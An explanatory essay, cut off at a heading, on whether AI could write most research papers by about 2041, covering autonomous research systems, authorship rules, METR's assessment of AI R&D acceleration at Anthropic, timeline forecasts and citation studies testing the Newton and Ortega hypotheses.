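# Could AI write most research papers within fifteen years, and what would that do to scientific progress?

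## What it would mean for AI to write most research papers

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can edit a scientist's prose, analyse data, prove theorems and, with the right tools, write a complete research paper. People disagree about how much of science they will take over, and how soon. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), has made one of the boldest forecasts. In an e-mail quoted in the *Nature* feature *Science in 2050* (Adam, 2026), he saw "a good likelihood" that superintelligent AI will have taken over all scientific research from people by 2050. He added that some people might still do science as a hobby, but they would contribute nothing useful.

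A shorter-range version of the prediction is that AI will write most research papers within fifteen years, or by about 2041. That is nine years earlier than 2050, but the claim about share is weaker, since "most" leaves room for a large human minority. Ross King, a University of Cambridge researcher who builds robot scientists, has made a related prediction. In Scientific American he called it almost certain that AI will become good enough to win Nobel prizes, and wondered only whether this will take 50 years or 10. But King was talking about the quality of the best AI discoveries, while a forecast about most papers concerns quantity. The futurist Richard Watson told Adam that forecasting works best 10 to 15 years ahead and turns into science fiction beyond about 20 years, which puts 2041 at the far edge of the best range and 2050 outside it.

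Some working scientists scorned Bostrom's forecast. In Sandwalk's *These AI predictions are becoming ridiculous!* (2026), a blogging biochemist asked when AI would be collecting fossils in Greenland or studying volcanoes in Hawaii. This objection counts more against the claim that AI could do all research than against the claim that it could write most papers, because people could keep doing the fieldwork while AI produced the larger number of papers based on existing data.

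Much also depends on what "superintelligent" means. Strictly, it describes AI that clearly outperforms the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field. Some writers use it more loosely. *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, applies it to current systems. In that looser sense, Bostrom's condition is already met and only his date is left to debate, so the strict sense is the useful one here.

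### Papers, preprints and peer review

A research paper sets out a question, a method and a result in enough detail for other specialists to check the work and build on it. Papers also establish who found something first, and universities and funders count them when they hire, promote and award grants. Counting papers made some sense while they were hard to write. In *Writing a paper is no longer a signal*, Lemire (2026), an editor at an established journal, recalls that a highly productive professor might have managed five solid manuscripts a year. He thinks a finished manuscript is no longer a sign of the effort behind it.

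arXiv hosts preprints, papers that authors post publicly before a journal has vetted them, in physics, mathematics, computer science and neighbouring fields. Volunteer experts screen submissions for basic standards, a much lighter check than peer review. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science because its administrators saw too much machine-written text among them. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found that machine-written text was increasing in ordinary research papers too.

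In peer review, an editor sends the manuscript to a few experts, who judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the result deserves publication. Computer scientists do much of their peer review through conferences, whose workshops have lower standards for acceptance. So a "paper" can be anything from a preprint that no reviewer has read to an article that passed a year of critical review, and AI could write most preprints long before it wrote most articles in good journals.

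### Three grades of AI involvement

"AI wrote the paper" can describe very different divisions of labour.

| Grade | Who chooses the question | Who does the research | Who writes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted writing | People | People | People, while a model edits, translates or drafts some of it |
| AI-executed research | People | Mostly AI | People or AI |
| Autonomous research | AI | AI | AI, and people change none of the content |

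A recent paper in pure mathematics shows how mathematicians and an AI can divide the work. Three mathematicians, Feng, Yun and Zhang, had been studying a formula in arithmetic geometry that depends on a family of constants called eigenweights. They could calculate some of these constants but did not know how to calculate all of them. The general calculation then went to Aletheia, an AI agent (a program that works through a long task by itself) that Feng, Trinh and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and described in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026). One part of Aletheia proposes a proof, another checks it for errors and a third revises it, until the checker approves the proof or the attempts run out.

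If Feng had found the general method himself and asked a chatbot to tidy his English, that would have been AI-assisted writing. Much everyday use is similarly modest. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use.

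This was AI-executed research. A person asked for the eigenweights of one type of mathematical group, then of a second and a third. Each time, Aletheia returned a fully correct solution using methods from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the three mathematicians. AI produced all the mathematics in the paper, while people posed the questions and wrote the final text. Feng and colleagues class the result as "essentially autonomous" because their scale is based on who supplied the core mathematics, regardless of who asked for it. Under the stricter definition in the table, it also matters who posed the questions.

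The same paper would be autonomous research only if Aletheia had identified eigenweights as a problem worth solving, solved it, and written an article that was released without changes.

Other systems have come closer to that. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave a coding agent one or two sentences about where to look (societal problems that open data could help explain). In each of five runs, the agent drafted 15 to 17 candidate questions, sent its top five to a different model for criticism, and chose one within 33 to 72 minutes. It then did the analysis on a laptop and wrote the paper in 6.5 to 11.7 working hours. A reviewing model from another company re-ran the study, and the agent revised its draft in response. Beyond the choice of a broad area, no person gave research advice at any point. Fujimura reported every run, including a pilot that he added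 to the count by amendment after seeing some of the results.

That last choice and the choice of which results to show make classification difficult. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) introduced The AI Scientist, a pipeline that generates ideas, runs machine learning experiments and writes them up. One of its manuscripts was the first fully AI-generated paper to score above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations. But, as Fujimura points out, people had set the research subfield and picked the most promising outputs for submission. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places The AI Scientist at the middle of a five-level scale that starts with human-only work. At that middle level, AI executes and humans verify. Anyone counting autonomous papers has to decide whether this kind of human selection disqualifies them,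 because a person who keeps only one paper in fifty has applied a good deal of scientific judgement in choosing it.

### Why AI stays off the byline

None of this work need appear in author lists. In January, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, or ICMJE (2026), added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals. That section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, tells authors not to list AI as an author or cite it as one. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* explains that an author must answer for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work, which a chatbot cannot do. People therefore remain responsible for whatever the AI produced, and they must disclose its use in both the cover letter and the paper. The Geological Society of America's *Authorship and Artificial Intelligence Tools Policy* also gives more practical reasons, since software cannot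 sign a copyright agreement or declare a conflict of interest.

The eigenweights paper followed the same principle, although AI had produced all of its mathematics. Feng and colleagues report that the mathematicians involved wanted only human authors, even where the AI's contribution would normally have earned a person co-authorship. They argue that a computer can check every step of a proof, but authors also vouch for things such as fair credit to earlier work, which no proof checker can guarantee.

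These rules concern accountability and allow AI to do any amount of the work. AI could therefore do most of the world's research and still be listed as an author on almost no papers. Fujimura mentions one exception, a venue that has accepted papers with AI first authors, but we won't be able to tell from bylines whether the prediction has come true. The evidence has to come from disclosure statements, which depend on honesty, from software that detects machine-written text, or from records of how the work was done. Detection software would flag a human study that a model had translated, and it would miss the eigenweights paper, in which people wrote up mathematics that AI had produced.

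### When autonomous papers could outnumber human ones

A small calculation shows how little a majority by count requires. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, and every paper that is not autonomous counts as human. Let human papers grow 6% a year, which doubles them about every 12 years, and let autonomous papers start at 1% of the human number. If *s* is the starting ratio, *g* the yearly growth of autonomous papers and *h* that of human papers, the two numbers become equal after

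*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)) years.

If autonomous papers double every year while human papers grow 6%, the ratio of autonomous to human papers grows by a factor of 2/1.06, or about 1.89, each year. At that rate, the ratio takes about 7 years to grow the hundredfold needed for autonomous papers to match human ones. To match them in exactly 15 years, the ratio must grow by a factor of the fifteenth root of 100, or about 1.36, each year. Multiplying by 1.06 to account for the growth in human papers gives 1.44, so autonomous papers would need to grow about 44% a year.

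Even if autonomous papers begin at only 0.1% of the human number, they would match it in about 11 years by doubling yearly, or in 15 years by growing 68% annually. The weak assumption is that growth stays steady. Journals and preprint servers could cap submissions, or readers could stop caring, and growth would then level off well before autonomous papers caught up.

Production capacity looks like a smaller obstacle. Zhang Zheng, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, describes FARS, a Shanghai company's system, in *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese website 虎嗅网. FARS wrote 100 short papers about AI in its first 228 hours, and later 166 more in 17 days, at over $1,000 each. At the later pace, a single installation would produce about 3,500 papers a year for upwards of $3.5 million. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of developments through June 2026, puts the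 lowest cost of a fully automated paper at $15. The survey also found that such systems did not yet consistently meet the standards of major venues. Papers that fall short still add to the total, so AI could write most papers without superintelligence, by cheaply repeating what systems can already do.

AI writing most papers would be weak evidence of progress, meaning growth in reliable and important knowledge. Fujimura's five papers are a fair sample of what such a majority would include. All five reached a revised final version, and the reviewing model reproduced the numbers in every first draft. Two other AI models judged the final papers to be at or near workshop level, with average overall scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They rated correctness well above novelty, and in 19 of 20 reviews they found the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. These reviewers were not calibrated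 against human decisions, so the exact scores deserve little trust, but the reviewer with access to the data and code also rated novelty low. The papers are competent and would all count toward the total, but they would add little to knowledge.

For this reason King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, wants researchers to report autonomy separately from the significance of a discovery. On his scale from 0 to 5, a fully autonomous Level 5 system may produce trivial or wrong results, while a Level 3 system, working on a question people have fixed, may find something important. AI could therefore also transform a field while writing only a small part of its literature.

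### Where the views part

Some expect AI to do most research soon, and welcome it. Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, argues that AI can do things human researchers cannot, even in groups. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* likens the change to industrial production, which put artisans out of work but also gave people better clothes. Others think major advances come from a few exceptionally talented people, in which case many more competent papers would change little unless AI could match those few. Others worry that extra papers could slow science by burying good work and exhausting the people who judge it. Some also think people will remain necessary however capable the machines become, whether to gather data in the field, decide what matters or take responsibility for the results. The disagreement depends on how much of the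 literature AI already writes, whether it can complete a whole project from question to reliable result, what limits progress once research labour is cheap, and who would choose the questions.

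## The case that AI will do most research within fifteen years

The case that AI will take over research begins with how quickly the supply of AI researchers could grow. A scientist needs more than twenty years of education, so a country can't quickly double its number of scientists, but a company that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as it has chips for. Supporters also argue that a model can absorb a field's literature far faster than a student can, and that wherever a computer can check the answers, a model can learn by trial and error and so go beyond anything people have shown it. Finally, they argue that AI can work on improving AI, which would make all of this happen sooner.

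Three supporters stress different parts of the case. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote mainly about what millions of copies of an AI model could do. Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, is more interested in whether AI can revive a science that seemed to be slowing down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relies on automatic checking and on AI that improves AI. None of them forecasts the share of papers that AI will write, so their dates refer to when AI will be able to do research.

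### Copying researchers

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It could work alone on a task for days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could control existing laboratory equipment. The chips used to train it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies at ten times human speed would put in as many hours of thought as ten million people.

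Hours of thought are a generous measure of research output, though. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that ten people working together produce less than ten times what one would produce alone in the same time. Extra copies therefore help least when they all work on one problem. Science has many separate problems, and copies working on different ones have less need to coordinate. Amodei himself cautions that the copies may have to wait for the physical world, or for slow software, to respond.

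### The years it takes to reach the frontier

Smith begins his essay by recalling that a few years ago economists were asking whether ideas were getting harder to find. On that pessimistic view, scientists have already made the easy discoveries, and society must employ ever more researchers just to sustain a fraction of the old pace of progress. Copying AI systems would help simply by supplying those researchers.

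A related problem is the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, students have more to learn before they reach the frontier, so careers start later and specialities become narrower. People cope by working in teams, but a specialist may never learn that someone in another field needs what they know. This is much less of a problem for a model trained on the literature of every field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls asking Amodei two years earlier why language models, with all their knowledge, were not connecting ideas from different fields to make discoveries. Patel now thinks they do so on a large scale in mathematics. The eigenweights result, which drew on a field unfamiliar to the three mathematicians, fits his description.

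This claim is the least speculative, because models already read faster and more widely than any person. But they can only read what somebody wrote down, and the literature leaves out laboratory tricks that technicians pass on to one another and failed experiments that nobody published.

Wide reading also doesn't bring back the easy discoveries that have already been made. In the reprinted essay *Love it or loathe it, AI is birthing a golden age*, Smith (2026) allows that AI may eventually meet diminishing returns but expects amazing progress over the next few decades. He cites a lecture by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as a sign that this progress has begun. Clark said that progress had started to accelerate in different parts of science over the past two years, though he has a stake in that being true. Smith also thinks it is far too early to tell how much AI will raise productivity in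 the economy.

### Learning by trial and error

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they depend on what people already know how to do. Reinforcement learning reduces this dependence. The model tries a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. Nobody has to know the solution beforehand, as long as the program can check whether an answer is correct. A proof checker can do the marking in mathematics, and a set of tests can do it in software. In machine learning, a researcher can train a small model with the new method and measure whether it performs better.

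Patel's main evidence is the speed of progress in mathematics. He writes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but that in the autumn of 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar reward. He expects similarly fast progress in AI research.

The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies need it even less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want understanding, and settling an obscure conjecture may add little of it. An AI company can profit from a long list of changes that make training cheaper or the model smarter, even if nobody fully understands them. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design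 behind today's language models, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in circulation. That surely looks easier in hindsight than it was, because Douglas knows which of those ideas turned out to matter.

Patel's reply also weakens the wider claim. If AI research suits current models because it needs little theory, then success there is weaker evidence about sciences that need a lot of it. Many fields also lack a quick, automatic way to score results. No program can score a new interpretation of a historical archive, and the final test of a new drug is a clinical trial.

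### AI that improves AI

Patel thinks AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. In his view, automating AI research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would at least equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

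Figures published by AI companies suggest that AI is already taking over some research work. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August, Patel reports. At Anthropic, by the company's own count, Claude "led" more than 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited such figures, and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

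Spending and lines of code measure activity. Estimates of useful output are lower, and they conflict. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used standard economic models to infer that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with him. When METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI tools, the median estimates were that the tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt answers of that size. Anthropic had also suggested a fourfold gain from its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats this as very unlikely if it means that staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

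A controlled experiment would provide stronger evidence than a survey. But when METR (2026) tried to repeat an earlier experiment, a growing number of software developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the measured speedup was probably too small.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed the company's internal data on test scores, staff numbers, AI use and the amount of computation used to train models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its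 models for the analysis.

The data covered models that Anthropic had never released. METR did not ask to try these models itself, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, but it could place them on the same timeline as the public ones by the date most employees got access. That helped to separate a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that with public models alone, a reader could still have argued that progress jumped once at Mythos and the trend was otherwise unchanged.

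Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. The team's evidence included an index that combines many tests into one score, which Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
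|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may reflect Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or its models being less tuned to the tests than its competitors'. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive. On the public numbers alone,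 the acceleration could be anything from slight to nearly threefold.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI it would have risen by about 20%. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A good invention can also speed up progress for a while. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

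Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said the information could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the redactions among the assessment's limitations but still considers its central finding significant. He adds that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

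METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had therefore reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions. Still, its conclusions did not simply repeat Anthropic's public line. Anthropic had said publicly in August that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. METR saw the private version of the same report, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

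### Why a doubling may need ten times the labour

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose algorithms contribute *a* to yearly growth and compute contributes *c*. To double the total while compute grows as before, algorithms must contribute

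2(*a* + *c*) − *c* = 2*a* + *c*.

Algorithms must now improve three times as fast if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if compute contributed half as much. Cotra is somewhat uncertain about the size of the speedup and uses a range of 2 to 3.

Improving algorithms in turn takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally and output grows with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so her very uncertain estimate is about 10 times as much labour. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is close to her figure, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

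If Cotra is roughly right, a tenfold increase in labour has doubled progress in a field where experiments run on computers. The same increase might raise progress by less in fields where experiments are slower.

### From AI research to the rest of science

METR measured how fast one company's models improve. It did not count papers or discoveries in any other science, and it considers even the link between its benchmarks and broader real-world ability uncertain. Extending the result to all research requires a further argument, and people have proposed two.

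The case assumes that other sciences will get similar help from AI. This is plausible for work that resembles AI research, such as simulation, statistics on existing data and much of theory, because the whole project can run on a computer. But unlike a university department, Anthropic can use its best models before anyone else and run them far more. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the gap in computing power between AI companies and ordinary users at something like 10,000 times. Anthropic can also tell within days or weeks whether many of its ideas work, while a field biologist may wait a season. Even at Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR mostly saw AI helping people do research, which is well short of doing research autonomously.

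Patel's argument avoids the problem of transfer because it relies on superintelligence. AI that outperforms the best experts in every field would not need each field to resemble machine learning. But the argument depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Each generation of models would have to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down, and computing power for experiments would have to keep up. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's data cover one year at one company, which is too short a record to show whether it will compound.

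The prediction that AI will write most papers, by count, depends on neither argument, since cheaply repeating what systems can already do might be enough. The stronger prediction that AI will do the research that matters most depends on Patel's argument.

### Forecasts and the record of forecasters

Sceptics answer that AI forecasters have been wrong before. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months, and it wasn't. His defenders can reply that he was early, since Tom's Hardware reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. One AI company's code is a generous test of a prediction about code in general, but the delay was shorter than many sceptics would have guessed.

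Some recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. In May, METR (2026) considered Claude Opus 4.6, then a few months old, incapable of research and development in key domains. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) reported that these capabilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Croxton (*'I was seriously wrong'*, 2026) covered experts who now thought superintelligence might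 arrive as early as 2027.

These changes of mind deserve some weight, but several of them followed the same METR assessment. If that assessment is wrong, the forecasts that rely on it will all be wrong too. Revenue provides a separate check. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, in early figures for 2026, at an annual rate of 8-fold. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, made up more of the total.

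Some forecasts of short timelines do not assume that progress will keep accelerating. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, uses METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. That length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Its median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is still only three years away. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, an earlier pilot study, was more cautious. If the trends of its time continued, AI might match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in under a decade.

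| Forecaster | Date | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, possibly much later |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | Median of three years |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that improves itself recursively | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, on a naive extrapolation |
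| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Near full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
| Nick Bostrom | 2026 | Superintelligent AI does all scientific research | "Good likelihood" by 2050 |

The dates range from 2026 to 2050, and they are for such different events that an average would be meaningless. Most of these people work at AI companies or write about AI for a living, so they don't represent scientists as a whole. Amodei and Clark also helped found a company whose value depends partly on such expectations.

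Amodei expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration that would begin only once such AI existed. His earliest date for it, 2026, looks slightly too early. With the year almost over, models meet parts of his definition: they prove unsolved theorems and complete long tasks alone. But a system that outdid Nobel laureates in most fields would presumably be making major contributions to model training by itself, and METR did not find that at Anthropic in October. His forecast for biology remains untested. Powerful AI would have to arrive by 2031 for even the ten-year version to finish by 2041. Biology would then have to speed up tenfold, whereas AI research at Amodei's own company has so far sped up about twofold.

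## The view that a few talented people produce the major advances

Copying an AI model multiplies the hours that go into research, but an older argument from the sociology of science holds that who does the research matters far more than how many hours it gets. On this view, most papers have little influence, and a small number of exceptional scientists make the advances that everyone else builds on. If that is true, AI could write 90% of papers by 2041 and barely change the growth of knowledge, unless it could also do what those few scientists do.

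People who hold this view disagree about how few people produce the major advances. In a review of the evidence, the blog Nintil quotes Donald Braben, who assumed about 300 transformative researchers for the whole twentieth century, and the physicist Lee Smolin, who counted perhaps two dozen visionaries in quantum gravity and quantum theory. Nintil's own estimate is 1 to 5% of practising scientists, which would be hundreds of thousands of people. Braben also thinks that almost every serious researcher could make a great discovery at some point, but very few ever try. His version of the view is more favorable to AI, because a program has no career to lose by pursuing an unpopular idea.

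### Newton's giants and Ortega's bees

Sociologists use the name "Newton hypothesis" for the view that a few talented people produce the major advances, after Isaac Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. The opposing view, the Ortega hypothesis, is that progress depends on many modest contributions by average scientists. It is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that experimental science owed much of its progress to men "astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre".

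Ortega's explanation was that science's methods are reliable enough for a researcher to isolate a tiny problem, work on it almost mechanically without much grasp of the foundations, and still find something new. He compared such researchers to bees in the cells of a hive. His description also fits an AI system that writes short papers on existing data.

Ortega would not have accepted all of the hypothesis that now carries his name. In the same chapter he argued that science also needs to be unified from time to time, and that mass specialisation cannot do this. Newton did it for physics, and Einstein had to absorb Kant and Mach before he could do it again. Ortega therefore thought science needed both geniuses and ordinary specialists. The later dispute is about whether the geniuses need the specialists' results.

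### What physicists cited

If average scientists supply the material for great discoveries, the best papers should cite them often. The sociologists Jonathan Cole and Stephen Cole checked whether this was true in physics. According to Nintil, they took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked up the people whose work it cited. Their paper *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) reported that a relatively small number of physicists produce the work on which later discoveries rest.

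| Researchers cited | Share of citations | Group's share overall |
|---|---|---|
| At the nine top departments | 60% | 21% |
| With more than 60 citations of their own | 43% | 8% |
| With at least one honorific award | 70% | 26% |

Each elite group received roughly three to five times as many citations as expected from its size. A second sample, from the journal *Physical Review*, included papers that had attracted little notice, and these also relied on the work of eminent scientists. This is evidence against the Ortega hypothesis, because it means even ordinary papers don't draw mainly on other ordinary papers.

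Fame might have produced this pattern, so the Coles compared physicists who had already won a Nobel prize with those who would win one later. Laureates of 1955 to 1965 averaged 58 citations in the 1961 index, while other scientists averaged 5.5. Laureates who had won in the preceding few years averaged 42, and those who had yet to win averaged 62. The prize can't explain the future winners' citations, though a good reputation could.

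From this they tentatively drew the unpopular conclusion that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists. In physics, by Nintil's account, that would have meant halving the number of new PhDs. They knew that 15 to 20% of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite, but argued that such work has many "functional equivalents", people who could have done it instead. The particle physicist Murray Gell-Mann would be much harder to replace than someone he cited once. They also responded to the objection that ordinary scientists train the great ones, saying that 80% of American Nobel laureates had taken their doctorates at nine universities. They left open whether a smaller profession would deter some of the brightest applicants.

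Dixon (1972) was less tentative in the British press. In *Shoddy research*, he wrote that the Coles had demolished a comforting belief, and asked why the number of unproductive scientists should not be curbed. He repeated their most striking figure, that 80% of the papers *Physical Review* published in one year had four or fewer citations in the 1966 index. That index counts only citations made in 1966, so the papers' lifetime totals would have been higher.

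The table could also just mean that the elite gets more than its share of citations. Some 40% of the citations went to physicists outside the top departments, and 57% to physicists without high citation counts of their own. The stronger conclusion that science could manage without the rest depends entirely on the claim about functional equivalents, which can't be tested with reference lists.

Stephen Cole later helped to undermine the conclusion himself. American physics departments hired many more assistant professors in the early 1960s and then cut back sharply. If they had been hiring weaker candidates during the boom, a smaller proportion of those hires should have become useful researchers. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, found that the proportion whose work earned at least one citation within three years stayed about the same. The number of contributing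 physicists therefore rose and fell in line with hiring. This suggests that more hiring brings more contributors, but one citation is a low bar, so the result doesn't show whether more hiring also brings more physicists of Gell-Mann's calibre.

### A larger test, and what citations miss

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the exercise on almost 870,000 articles and conference papers from 2003. They ranked papers by the citations they later received and compared the references in the top 1% with those in middle-ranked papers. If Ortega was right, both groups should cite medium-impact work equally. If progress is a matter of luck, a view the sociologists Turner and Chubin had called the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, a paper's rank should be unrelated to the rank of the work it cites.

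The link appeared in all four broad fields, in the direction the Newton hypothesis predicts. It was strong in the life and health sciences and much weaker in the physical and social sciences, though the social science result deserves little weight because the database covered only 3% of the references in that field. To rule out the possibility that researchers were citing papers just because they were already famous, Bornmann and his co-authors repeated the test using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how often they would be cited. The pattern hardly changed.

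Papers on a busy research topic cite one another and all collect many citations, which could explain part of this pattern. Bornmann and colleagues also acknowledge that a notable share of the references in top papers were to medium-impact work. Nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without that work.

Michael and Barbara MacRoberts raised a more basic objection in the 1980s, arguing that reference lists leave out much of what influenced a paper. If a paper combines the findings of ten earlier ones, later authors may cite only that paper, so one person gets credit for all eleven. Einstein's early work cited nobody formally, although it owed a great deal to Mach and Planck.

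Nintil replies that authors now cite much more thoroughly, and that adding the missing references might make citations more unequal. If everyone who mentioned PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, cited the paper behind it, an already famous paper would get even more citations. This is a reasonable guess for famous methods, but it is less convincing for the many small improvements to instruments and techniques that experimenters use without citing anyone. Ortega had this kind of work in mind, so the citation tests are weakest at measuring the contributions most relevant to his claim.

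Early luck can also bring a scientist more citations. A little fame attracts attention, which brings more fame, a process the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. Nintil describes a test by Pierre Azoulay and others, who tracked papers that biomedical scientists had published before winning a prestigious award. The award could not have improved those papers, so any extra citations must have come from prestige. On average the papers gained about one citation, and those published two or more years before the award gained none. An effect of that size would not create an elite by itself, but it could compound through money and jobs. The University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'* quotes a researcher who expects funds and citations to keep concentrating, because funders and employers increasingly use citation counts to measure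 excellence.

### Price's square-root law

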